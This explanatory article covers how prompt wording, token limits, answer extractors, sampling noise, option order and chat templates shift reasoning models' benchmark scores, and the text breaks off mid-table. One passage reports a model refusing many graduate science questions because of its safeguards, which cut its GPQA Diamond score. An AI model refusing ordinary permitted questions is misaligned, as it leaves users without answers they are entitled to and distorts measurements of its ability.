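# How Elicitation and Answer Extraction Change the Benchmark Scores of Reasoning Models

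## How a model's answer becomes a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. The score is usually the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. Researchers now use many mathematics and science benchmarks to test reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps before giving an answer. An evaluator decides how to word the question, how long the model may reason, and what to do if it reaches that limit. These choices are part of elicitation, the process of getting answers from a model. A program then performs answer extraction, which means finding the final answer in a response that can be many pages long. Changes to either elicitation or extraction can raise or lower a score even when the model stays the same.

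### One question, from dataset to score

The *GPQA Diamond* results page from Vals AI, a company that tests language models, shows one physics question in full. Two quantum states have lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the model must pick the energy difference that would let a physicist tell the two levels apart: 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts (eV). A state with lifetime τ has an energy spread of roughly ħ/τ, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ eV·s. The shorter-lived state therefore has a spread of about 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ eV, and 10⁻⁴ eV is the only option larger than this.

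The dataset supplies the question, the four options and the correct choice. The evaluation harness is the software that sends out the questions, collects the responses and computes the score. It also orders the options and assigns them letters. For example, 10⁻⁴ eV is option C in one of the two prompts that Vals AI prints and option D in the other. The key, which is the stored correct answer, has to change to match the order.

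Testers put each question inside a prompt template, which is text that stays the same for every question. Vals AI asks the model to reason step by step and then answer in the form "The correct answer is (insert answer here)." Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, asks for a last line such as "Answer: A". There is no standard wording. The research group Epoch AI compared four popular harnesses on this benchmark and found four different templates and three different default values for temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next piece of text.

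The model then generates its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Response length varies widely between models. In Vals AI's runs, GPT-5.6 Sol used about 4,800 tokens per question and DeepSeek V4 used about 32,700. Many models also have a reasoning effort setting, such as low, medium or high, that controls how much they reason before answering. At any temperature above zero, the model chooses tokens partly at random, so running the same prompt again can produce a different answer.

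A model stops generating either when it finishes its reasoning and gives an answer, called a natural completion, or when it reaches the token limit, the most tokens the evaluation allows for one question. A response cut off at the limit may contain pages of sound physics but no answer. Artificial Analysis gives reasoning models the maximum output their developers permit and limits other models to 16,384 tokens.

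An extractor is the rule or program that picks out the final answer from a model's response. Vals AI uses a regular expression, a search pattern for text. Suppose the response to this question ends with "The correct answer is (C)." The pattern matches "answer is (C)", "Answer: (C)" and two close variants, so the response passes. It doesn't match "The correct answer is C", without the brackets, or "The correct answer is 10⁻⁴ eV", even though the value is correct.

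Artificial Analysis uses a more lenient extractor. It first looks for "Answer:" followed by a letter, then tries eight fallback patterns in order, and always takes the last match in case the model has corrected itself. These patterns would recover the C without brackets but not the answer in electronvolts. One late fallback accepts any capital letter at the end of a response, so if no earlier pattern matched, the extractor would return the "V" from the unit.

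The extracted answer goes to a grader, which is the rule, program or model that decides whether it matches the answer key. Letters are trivial to compare, and Vals AI's search for the correct letter extracts and grades the answer in one step. Mathematical answers are harder to compare because the same number can be written in different ways, such as 3/2 and 1.5. For competition problems, Artificial Analysis used a symbolic algebra library to check whether two expressions were equivalent, with a language model as a backup. The grader gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and a response with no extractable answer normally gets 0.

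The last step is averaging. Most published scores are estimates of pass@1, the probability that a single attempt is correct. This is the k = 1 case of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Lambert explains in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that evaluators estimate pass@k by generating n attempts at a question, counting the c that succeed, and computing 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For pass@1, this reduces to c/n. A model that gets our physics question right in 12 of 16 attempts scores 0.75 on it, and the benchmark score is the mean of these values over all questions.

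Averaging scores over repeated attempts reduces the effect of chance. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* describes pass@1 scores averaged over several trials on smaller benchmarks.

### The score as a formula

For a benchmark of N questions with one attempt each, the whole chain fits in two lines:

score = (1/N) · Σᵢ grade( extract(responseᵢ), keyᵢ )

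responseᵢ = model( promptᵢ, reasoning effort, token limit )

If the model attempts each question several times, the score is averaged over the attempts as well as the questions. The second line leaves out other settings the evaluator controls, such as temperature, tools and how refusals are handled. Together with the prompt, effort and token limit, these make up the elicitation procedure.

The formula separates three things that a single percentage combines. The first is the model's ability, meaning the share of questions it would answer correctly under conditions that suited it, which is not observed directly. The second is how well the model does under the test procedure, which can be seen in its responses. The third is what reaches the grader after extraction, and only this counts toward the score.

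A case from 2026 shows how much a benchmark score can depend on procedure rather than ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused many science questions because of the company's safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI had the refused questions retried on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which produced a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond. Counting the refusals as failures lowered the score to 55.56%. Claude Fable 5's knowledge of chemistry was the same in both calculations. Neither score measures it cleanly, since the lower one treats refusals as failures and the higher one includes another model's answers.

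Losses can also come entirely from extraction. Random guessing on GPQA Diamond would score 25%, yet Epoch AI measured 15% for Yi-34B-Chat and 13% for open-mistral-7b, each over 16 runs. These older chat models often failed to write "Answer:" and a letter, and Epoch AI's scoring gave such responses no credit. When a missing answer counts as wrong, the score equals the extraction rate (the share of responses in which the extractor finds any answer) multiplied by the accuracy of the extracted answers. For example, a hypothetical model with a 37.5% extraction rate and 40% accuracy on extracted answers would score 15%.

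Evaluators often cannot tell from the score alone which kind of loss has occurred. In Vals AI's table, Laguna M.1 scores 27.0%, barely above chance, after using about 17,700 tokens per question. Laguna XS.2, judging by its name a smaller model in the same family, scores 55.1%. Vals AI gives no reason for the gap. Laguna M.1 may be bad at graduate science, but reasoning that ran into a limit or answers in an unexpected format could produce the same score. Evaluators can find out by reading the responses. If they have kept them, they can also test a different extractor with almost no extra work, whereas testing a different prompt or token limit means running the model again.

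### Why extraction became a problem

Older multiple-choice tests barely needed an extractor. The evaluator gave the model the question followed by "Answer:", compared the probabilities it assigned to the letters A to D, and took the most probable one as its answer. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* that evaluators can't compare letters directly for a reasoning model, because it has to write before it answers. They also found that five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families scored 3.7 to 11.8 percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, when they reasoned in writing than when the evaluator compared letter probabilities.

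A person or program has to read the response to extract the model's answer. Jo and colleagues found that the same model might give a letter, put its answer in a typeset box, or write out the text of an option, such as "fornix", without a letter. The extractor has to recognize all of these formats and avoid mistaking an option the model considered and rejected for its answer.

### The benchmarks and where models stand in late 2026

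Six benchmarks appear often in research on these effects. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page describe most of them.

| Benchmark | Questions | Content | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 in the test set | Grade-school word problems | Usually a number |
| MATH-500 | 500, drawn from the 12,500 in MATH | Competition mathematics | Number or expression |
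| AIME | 30 a year | American Invitational Mathematics Examination | Whole number from 0 to 999 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198, drawn from the 448 in GPQA | Graduate biology, physics and chemistry | One of four letters |
| MMLU | 15,908 | 57 academic and professional subjects | One of four letters |
| MMLU-Pro | About 12,000 | Harder questions in 14 subjects | One of up to ten letters |

How much a small score difference means depends on the number of questions in the benchmark. In a single run, one question is worth 3.3 percentage points on AIME, half a point on GPQA Diamond and less than a hundredth of a point on MMLU. The form of the answer also matters, because a whole number is easy to compare with the answer key, while a MATH-500 answer may have many equivalent forms. Guessing yields 25% with four options, about 10% with ten, and almost nothing on the mathematics sets.

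GPQA Diamond has the best current data. Domain experts wrote the GPQA questions to be hard to answer by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled non-experts scored 34% on the full set after spending more than half an hour per question with web access, while experts in the relevant field scored 65%. The Diamond subset keeps the questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on this subset when the benchmark came out.

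Leading models now score about 96%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 96.0% for that model, its best result at any effort setting. Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% at its "xhigh" setting and 96.1% at "max". In Epoch AI's runs, which LLM Reference republishes, GPT-6 Astra scored 95.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 96.4%. The three evaluators used different procedures, but their scores for GPT-6 Astra are within half a point of each other, the equivalent of one question.

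Developers' and independent evaluators' scores on GPQA Diamond used to differ much more. In October 2024, Anthropic reported 65% for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got 55%, plus or minus 3, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to evaluation settings but could not say which ones, because evaluators often don't report their prompt and temperature. Today's closer agreement helps readers of GPQA Diamond leaderboards, but part of it is probably a ceiling effect, because scores have little room to differ when a model misses only eight questions.

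The other five benchmarks get less attention from the leading labs. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra include none of them, and Google DeepMind's main table for Gemini 4 leaves out all six. The figures that exist are high:

- On MMLU, the leaderboard site CodeSOTA lists 92.4% for GPT-5.2 in February 2026, up from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020.
- On the 2026 AIME, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page reports 89.2% without tools for a 31-billion-parameter open-weight model, well short of the frontier in size.
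- On GSM8K, Jo and colleagues got 95.0% from the open-weight Qwen3-32B in 2025, using a second request that asked the model to restate its final answer.

Artificial Analysis dropped MATH-500 from its main index in August 2025 and MMLU-Pro and AIME 2025 in January 2026, and it no longer reports any of the three for new models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) also removed GPQA Diamond from the index, calling it saturated, and Vals AI has stopped running it on new releases for the same reason. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a general pattern of tests meant to last for years becoming saturated within months. GPQA Diamond is nearly solved for leading models, and GSM8K, MMLU and AIME appear to be as well. MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro have largely dropped out of use for these models.

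A benchmark can be nearly solved at scores below 100%. Lambert notes that most benchmarks level off between 90% and 95% because some of the answer keys are wrong. In that range, a one-point gap between two models may reflect faulty questions or the extractor more than ability in science. Many of the controlled experiments use small open-weight models, partly because their scores on these tests still have plenty of room to move and anyone can run them under any settings.

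The harder tests that have replaced older ones are scored through the same steps. Artificial Analysis now uses HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 open-answer questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-vetted problems. Because the responses have no answer-choice letters to search for, a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, extracts the final answer and judges whether it means the same as the key.

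## How much scores vary by chance

A model that takes the same test twice under the same procedure usually gets two different scores, because it generates its answers with some randomness. This sampling noise is the baseline for judging every other effect on a score. A two-point gain from a new prompt means little if rerunning the old prompt can also move the score by two points.

### The variance of a score

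Suppose a benchmark has n questions and the model attempts each one K times. Each attempt at question i succeeds with probability pᵢ, so its score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This variance is largest, at 0.25, when the model succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Averaging K independent attempts divides the variance by K. Averaging over the n questions then makes the part of the benchmark score's variance that comes from generation equal to mean[p(1 − p)]/(nK).

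The choice of questions adds variance of its own. The benchmark's writers could have produced another set, just as good, on which the model would have had a different average. If p varies between questions with variance Var(p), this part is Var(p)/n. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adds the two together:

variance of score = Var(p)/n + mean[p(1 − p)]/(nK)

The square root of this is the standard error. K appears only in the second term, so repeated runs shrink the generation part and leave the question part alone. When K = 1, the sum simplifies to P(1 − P)/n, where P is the average score. This means anyone can work out the standard error of a single run from the score and the number of questions:

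- GPQA Diamond, 198 questions, score of 77%: √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) ≈ 3.0 percentage points.
- AIME, 30 questions, score of 50%: √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 9.1 percentage points.

How much repetition helps depends on how the difficulty is spread. Miller works through a case in which p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that Var(p) is 1/12 and the mean of p(1 − p) is 1/6. On a 30-question AIME, those values give the following standard errors, in percentage points:

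| Runs per question | Generation part | Question part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 64 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 |

Going from 16 runs to 64 barely changes the total. On many tests repetition helps even less, because the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails most of the questions. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems, at a low temperature of 0.3. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, and no model's by more than 23%.

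Whether the question part matters depends on the claim. An estimate of how good a model is at graduate science in general needs both parts, but a test of whether two procedures give different scores on the same 198 questions can leave the question part out. Evaluators ignore this distinction when they treat every run of every problem as an independent observation. When Zhou and colleagues examined this approach, the resulting interval was about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as it should have been for a claim about the 99 problems tested.

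This distinction helps to explain the ten-point gap, noted earlier, between Anthropic's and Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both evaluators used the same questions, so only generation noise could have separated the scores by chance. That noise is at most 0.9 points over Epoch AI's 16 runs, and at most 3.4 points for Anthropic's score, even if Anthropic ran the test only once. The two combine to at most 3.5 points, and the gap was nearly three times as large. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, which supports Epoch AI's view that the settings were responsible.

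For a leading model at 96%, the standard error of a single run on GPQA Diamond is about 1.4 points. The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable at such high scores and on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small benchmarks and found that these intervals were generally too narrow. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The method fails when a model answers all 30 AIME problems correctly, because the formula then gives a standard error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which still works near 0% and 100%. The Wilson interval for 30 out of 30 runs from 88.6% to 100%.

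### What repeated runs show

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine open-weight models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023 (40 competition problems). They ran each model with 20 random seeds, the numbers that start the random choices made during generation. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between seeds, with the most variation on the two small sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

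The top of that range, 15 points, is implausibly high for a standard deviation. If attempts are independent, a 30-question test can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, and the paper's main results table, based on ten seeds, has none above 8.9 on AIME. The 15 points may be the difference between the best and worst of the 20 runs, which would typically be almost four standard deviations. Even so, the scores in the table still vary considerably between runs. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so two single runs would often differ by five points or more.

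Hochlehnert and colleagues advise averaging at least ten runs on sets as small as AIME, and they used three on larger sets. Averaging ten runs would cut the 4.8-point variation to about 1.5 points. Ten runs are therefore enough to detect a large effect but not a one-point difference between prompts.

Averaging over many more samples does make scores repeatable. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested four DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with 64 samples per question, then repeated the whole evaluation without changing anything. On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, the two sets of scores differed by 0.0 to 1.4 points. The 7B model had the largest difference, going from 54.4% to 55.8% on AIME 2024. This agrees well with the results of Hochlehnert and colleagues, who measured a standard deviation of 6.3 points for single runs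 of that model. Averaging 64 runs should reduce this to 0.8 points, so a difference of about 1.1 points between two such averages would not be unusual.

The repeats have to be independent for this to work. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues generated 16 responses per question but reused one seed for all of them. For the 1.5B model, the average did not change after the first response in 37 of 48 cases, because the later responses added no new information. An evaluator who reports 16 runs with a fixed seed may therefore in effect be reporting one. Scores varied far more between seeds than they had between ordinary repeat trials, and some small models with lucky seeds matched larger ones.

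There is less evidence on current frontier models, and it comes from other kinds of test. *DecoyCount* (2026), a benchmark for counting objects in images, includes three repeats of every model and condition. The standard deviation ranged from 0.19 points for GPT-6 Astra to 2.47 for Kimi K3, so a gap that is meaningful for one model can be noise for another. Three repeats give only a rough estimate for any one model. Pooling all the models and conditions gave a standard deviation of 0.70 points, so two single runs need to differ by about 1.9 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) describes five further runs of Astra Max on each of 29 science tasks, in which four tasks produced 71% of the variation between runs. This fits the formula, in which tasks whose outcome rarely changes between runs contribute almost nothing to the generation part.

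Evaluators can estimate noise better from the same data by measuring the variance within each question across runs and averaging over questions, rather than measuring the spread of the runs' overall scores. Wang (2025) compares the two methods in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate based on overall scores was about 500 times more variable than the one based on within-question variance. Reported standard deviations based on the overall scores of three or five runs are therefore unreliable.

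### Temperature, hardware and software

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove generation noise. At that setting, the model always picks the most probable next token. Suppose its chances of success on a set of true/false questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes a certain success and every chance below it a certain failure. This removes the generation noise but raises Var(p) from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run stays the same, and repeating the run can no longer reduce any of it.

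Temperature can also change the average score. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied it from 0 to 1 and saw accuracy change by up to 15 points, with the best scores generally at higher temperatures. Varying top_p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens, changed accuracy by up to 8 points. Testing at temperature zero is therefore a different procedure from testing at a higher temperature, and it often produces lower scores.

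Even at temperature zero, a model can give different answers to the same question. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type and number of graphics processors (GPUs) and on the batch size, the number of questions processed at once. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one point where a model's responses diverged between two settings. In one setting, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, both had about 46.6%, with "have" ahead by a hundredth of a percentage point. A single different word can change the rest of a long chain of reasoning.

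Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero in 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across these combinations, compared with the 6.3 points Hochlehnert and colleagues found for the same model with ordinary random sampling. The standard deviation was zero with FP32, a more precise 32-bit format that doubles memory use and running time. The two models not trained for long reasoning varied by less than 2 points even in BF16.

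Yuan and colleagues also tested random sampling. With 16 runs per question on AIME 2024, the 7B model's average score in BF16 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six hardware settings. With 64 runs, the standard deviation fell to 0.4 points, and it was below 1 point for all four models in every number format. Under random sampling, changing the hardware affects scores much like drawing a new set of random samples, and averaging over many runs removes most of the effect.

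Users of commercial models usually can't choose the hardware or the number format. The provider's servers also group requests from many customers into batches. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), citing the company Thinking Machines Lab, gives this batching as a main reason why hosted models vary at temperature zero. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1 Nano on three tasks, using three ways of organizing its problem-solving, and found that results varied about as much between runs at temperature zero as at 0.7.

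Some reported hardware effects are probably partly sampling noise. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters and found differences of up to 8 points on AIME 2024. If each cluster's figure was an average of ten runs, and single runs had a standard deviation of 6 points, each average would have a standard error of nearly 2 points. The highest and lowest of five such averages would typically differ by more than 4 points even on identical hardware. Noise may also explain part of the difference they found between two evaluation harnesses, lighteval and evalchemy. One model scored 26.6% in both, while another scored 22.2% and 17.7%, but each figure came from only three seeds. Sun and colleagues used 64 samples per question and found that splitting a model across two GPUs, rather than running it on one, changed scores by less than 2 points, in no consistent direction.

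### Errors that more runs cannot fix

Averaging repeated runs reduces noise, which raises some scores and lowers others, but not bias, which shifts every score in the same direction. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, but the extractor misses one in ten of its correct answers. The score will center on 63% however often the evaluator runs the test. If the generation noise is 2 points in a single run, averaging 16 runs will reduce it to half a point, which makes the score look more reliable even though it is still seven points too low.

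Potatmitis and colleagues tested ten strategies for getting GPT-4.1 Nano to solve problems, from asking for a direct answer to searching through many partial solutions. They then clarified the prompts, improved the answer extractors and ran everything again. Average scores rose by between 3.6 and 20.7 points for all ten strategies, but the confidence intervals did not get narrower. The direct approach, for example, went from 10.6% (interval 10% to 12%) to 31.3% (interval 28% to 34%). They concluded that the fixes had corrected bias but left the variance between runs unchanged.

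The experiment is limited evidence about reasoning models because GPT-4.1 Nano is not one. The authors also changed prompts and parsers together, so the results don't separate the two effects. Some widening of the spread is expected when a score rises from 11% toward 50%, because p(1 − p) grows. Still, the direct approach gained about 21 points from these changes, and rerunning the original setup would not have produced that gain.

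### Comparing two procedures

An evaluator can compare two extractors by applying both to the same stored outputs. Suppose there are 3,168 saved responses, 16 for each GPQA Diamond question, and the new extractor finds 95 correct answers that the old one missed, while losing none. The score rises by 3.0 points. Generation noise doesn't contribute to that difference, because both extractors process the same text. If both are fixed rules, rerunning them will give the same result. The only uncertainty is whether the gain would be similar on other responses or questions.

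Two prompts are harder to compare, because the model has to produce new responses for each one. Even two copies of the same prompt would give different scores. The evaluator can remove most of the effect of question difficulty by pairing, which means subtracting one prompt's result from the other's on each question before averaging. The variance of the average difference between prompts A and B is:

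Var(p_A − p_B)/n + (mean[p_A(1 − p_A)] + mean[p_B(1 − p_B)])/(nK)

The first term is small when both prompts find the same questions easy and the same questions hard. The second contains the generation noise from both prompts, and only repeated runs reduce it. Here is an invented example with ten questions and 20 runs per prompt, showing the number of correct answers:

| Question | Prompt A | Prompt B | Difference |
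|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 19 | 20 | +1 |
| 3 | 17 | 19 | +2 |
| 4 | 14 | 13 | −1 |
| 5 | 12 | 17 | +5 |
| 6 | 10 | 13 | +3 |
| 7 | 7 | 13 | +6 |
| 8 | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 52% | 62% | +10 points |

The differences average 2 answers out of 20, or 10 points, with a standard deviation of 2.26 answers. Dividing that by √10 gives a standard error of 0.71 answers, or 3.6 points. The average difference is 2.8 times its standard error. For ten questions, the t-test threshold at the usual 5% level is 2.26, so prompt B's advantage is statistically significant. The 95% interval for the advantage is wide, from about 2 to 18 points.

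An unpaired test on the same numbers would not detect the difference between the prompts. The questions range from trivial to impossible, so each prompt's score has a large standard error on its own, and the standard error of the difference is 16 points. A single paired run would also have missed it. Generation noise accounts for essentially all of the paired test's 3.6-point standard error, which would have been √20 times larger with one run per prompt instead of 20, again about 16 points.

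Wang found the same pattern on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two typical models scoring around 50%, an unpaired comparison of single runs can detect a difference of about 11 points. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. This is compatible with the small benefit from repetition that Zhou and colleagues measured, because they looked at one model's score, where most of the variation comes from differences in question difficulty. Pairing removes most of that variation and leaves generation noise as the larger part. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, runs paired comparisons on evaluation results.

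Miller gives a formula for planning such a comparison. With 198 questions and two different models, the smallest difference that a test would detect 80% of the time is 13.2 points with one run each and 7.5 points with ten. This difference should be smaller for two prompts given to the same model, because the relative difficulty of the questions usually changes less between prompts than between models. If relative difficulty didn't change at all, the formula would give 11.5 points for one run each and 3.6 points for ten.

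## Prompt wording and question format

Two evaluators can take the same question from the same dataset and still give a model different text to read. They may differ in:

- the wording of the instruction, and whether it comes before or after the question
- the answer format they request, such as a letter on the last line or a number in a box
- the system message, which is background text placed ahead of the question, such as "You are a helpful assistant"
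- the chat template, which is the set of special markers that a model saw in training around each turn of a conversation
- worked examples, which are sample questions with answers placed before the real one
- the order of the options, which determines the letter of the correct one

Most choices of prompt wording and question format change the score of a model that can reason at length by a few points or less. The same choices can lower the score of a small model, or one that has to answer immediately, by more than half.

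### Four templates for one benchmark

Epoch AI compared four GPQA Diamond harnesses: two from OpenAI, one from the research group EleutherAI and one from the chip company Groq.

| Harness | Text before the question | Text after the options | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI lm-evaluation-harness | "What is the correct answer to this question:" | "Let's think step by step:" | None | 0.0 for hosted models |
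| OpenAI simple-evals | Instructions to think step by step and to end with a line such as "Answer: C" | None | Varies by model; none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | None | Request to give the final answer as A, B, C or D | None | 1.0 |
| Groq openbench | Same as simple-evals, but without "think step by step" | None | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

Only the simple-evals and openbench templates ask for a last line in a fixed format, which makes the answer easy to extract. This lm-evaluation-harness template doesn't specify an answer format, so the extractor has to handle whatever the model writes. Two of the templates tell the model to think step by step, which is probably redundant for a reasoning model but can change how an older chat model responds.

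Epoch AI also tested different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, at high reasoning effort. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. These differences were not statistically significant with only 198 questions, and scores varied about as much when Epoch AI repeated a single implementation. The results make a very large effect unlikely, but the test could easily have missed a prompt that lowered scores by three percentage points.

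### The instruction's position and the question's text

Sun and colleagues had a better chance of detecting small effects because they averaged 64 samples per question and changed one setting at a time. Their standard setup put the instruction after the question, included the diagrams in AIME problems, and made option A the correct answer to every GPQA Diamond question. They tested the four DeepSeek-R1-Distill models and 16 other open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

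The AIME instruction was to think step by step and put the final answer in a box. Moving it in front of the question changed the scores of the four DeepSeek models by at most 2 points. Across all 20 models, the median change was 0.7 points on AIME 2024 and about 0.5 on AIME 2025, which is no more than chance would produce. Five models' scores changed by 2 to 3 points on AIME 2024, and four of those models had only 1.5 billion parameters. Scores were usually higher with the instruction after the question. Sun and colleagues suggest that this order may match the format used in training, but they did not test this.

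The paper compares these changes with the difference between two identical runs, which was 0.0 points for 18 of the 20 models on AIME 2024. Independent samples should differ by about a point, so the reruns may have reused random seeds. If so, the reruns understate the noise, and some of the smaller effects in the paper are not real.

The text of the question can vary too. Some AIME problems come with a diagram, which a text-only model can receive only as drawing code. Some public copies of the test include this code, and others leave it out. Models usually did better with the complete diagrams. The largest change in score from switching copies was 3.9 points, for the 32B DeepSeek model on AIME 2025. The test has only 30 problems, so a single problem that is much harder without its diagram could account for most of that change.

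### The order of the options

On GPQA Diamond, moving the correct answer affected scores more than moving the instruction had on AIME. Scores were highest when the correct answer was always A. Moving it to B, C or D changed the four DeepSeek models' scores by 3.2 to 8.6 points. The effect averaged 8.3 points across the ten models with 1.5 billion parameters and 4.0 points across the ten larger ones.

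Sun and colleagues also kept the correct answer first but listed the letters out of order, for example B, A, C, D. This changed scores by 5 to 16 points across the 20 models. It is the largest effect in the paper, but it matters little in practice because evaluators normally list the letters in order.

A tendency to favor A when guessing would explain why the correct answer's position affects scores. Suppose a model can solve half of the questions and guesses on the rest, choosing A 40% of the time instead of 25%. It will score 70% if A is always correct, but only 62.5% if the evaluator shuffles the options. Sun and colleagues interpret the lower scores after shuffling as evidence that random ordering makes the models' choices less stable. A simpler explanation is that the fixed order raised the models' scores because they favor A, and shuffling removed that advantage.

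This can distort comparisons between published scores, because some open-source harnesses put the correct answer at A by default. With A always correct, Sun and colleagues' scores for the DeepSeek models were higher than the ones DeepSeek had published:

| Model | DeepSeek's published score | Score with A always correct | Difference | Change when the correct answer moved from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
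| 1.5B | 33.8% | 40.3% | +6.5 | 8.6 |
| 7B | 49.1% | 54.7% | +5.6 | 5.5 |
| 14B | 59.1% | 61.3% | +2.2 | 3.2 |
| 32B | 62.1% | 67.4% | +5.3 | 6.1 |

The last two columns are similar for every model, so the position of the correct answer may explain most of the gap, although other settings could also have differed. Evaluators can avoid the problem by shuffling the options separately for each question and each run.

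### Chat templates

If an evaluator leaves out the chat template's markers, the model receives plain text to continue, not a message to answer.

Hochlehnert and colleagues compared three ways of presenting mathematics problems: a math-specific instruction and the question in the model's own chat template, only the question in the template, and the question alone. Models did best with both the instruction and the template. Leaving out the template lowered scores, especially for instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests. Hochlehnert and colleagues note that base models, which have not had this training, may do better without any prompt.

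Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, a study of what happens when a model skips or repeats some of its layers. Applying the chat template lowered the accuracy of all six models they tested, even though all were instruction-tuned. The losses ranged from 0.5 points for Qwen3-8B to 39 points for Qwen3-32B, which fell from 40% to 1%. Each test used only 200 questions, so chance could explain the two smallest losses but not the largest.

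The two experiments differ mainly in how much the models could write. Hochlehnert and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 tokens, enough for a long chain of reasoning. Westerhoff and colleagues allowed 50, turned off thinking mode and told the models to give only the final answer. Their prompt contained a worked example and ended with "Answer:", so a model prompted without a chat template only had to continue the pattern. With the template, the same text became a message to a chat assistant. Chat assistants tend to explain their answers, and an explanation can easily use up 50 tokens before the model gives an answer.

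This explanation is partly an inference, because Westerhoff and colleagues did not break down the losses in this test, and for three of the models they added a system message along with the template. It is supported by another of their results, in which Qwen3-32B scored 51.4% when they used the chat template but presented the worked example as an earlier exchange in the conversation. That was higher than its score with any of their prompts that had no template, so the markers were not the problem for this model. For a reasoning model with room to reason, Hochlehnert and colleagues' result is more relevant, and the model's own template is the better choice.

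Evaluators who use a hosted model usually can't check the chat template, because the provider applies it. Epoch AI lists outdated chat templates as one reason the same open-weight model can score differently across providers.

A chat template can also clash with the scoring method. An evaluator who compares the probabilities of the letters A to D has to do so at the exact point where the model would write its answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions and compared these probabilities at the first position after the template, where the answer did not reliably appear. The model scored 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing. On the same questions, it scored 75.2% to 77.2% in three other setups where the prompt and scoring method were compatible. Verma found smaller gaps of 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 points for Mistral-7B,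 so a scoring method that works for one family of models may fail for another.

### Answer instructions and worked examples

Westerhoff and colleagues tried six prompts on 10,000 questions from GSM8K and MATH, again with a 50-token limit. The table gives each model's accuracy with four of them. The first two are plain text, and the last two use the chat template.

| Model | "Output ONLY the final answer" | Same, with a worked example | "No explanation" | Same, with a worked example |
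|---|---|---|---|---|
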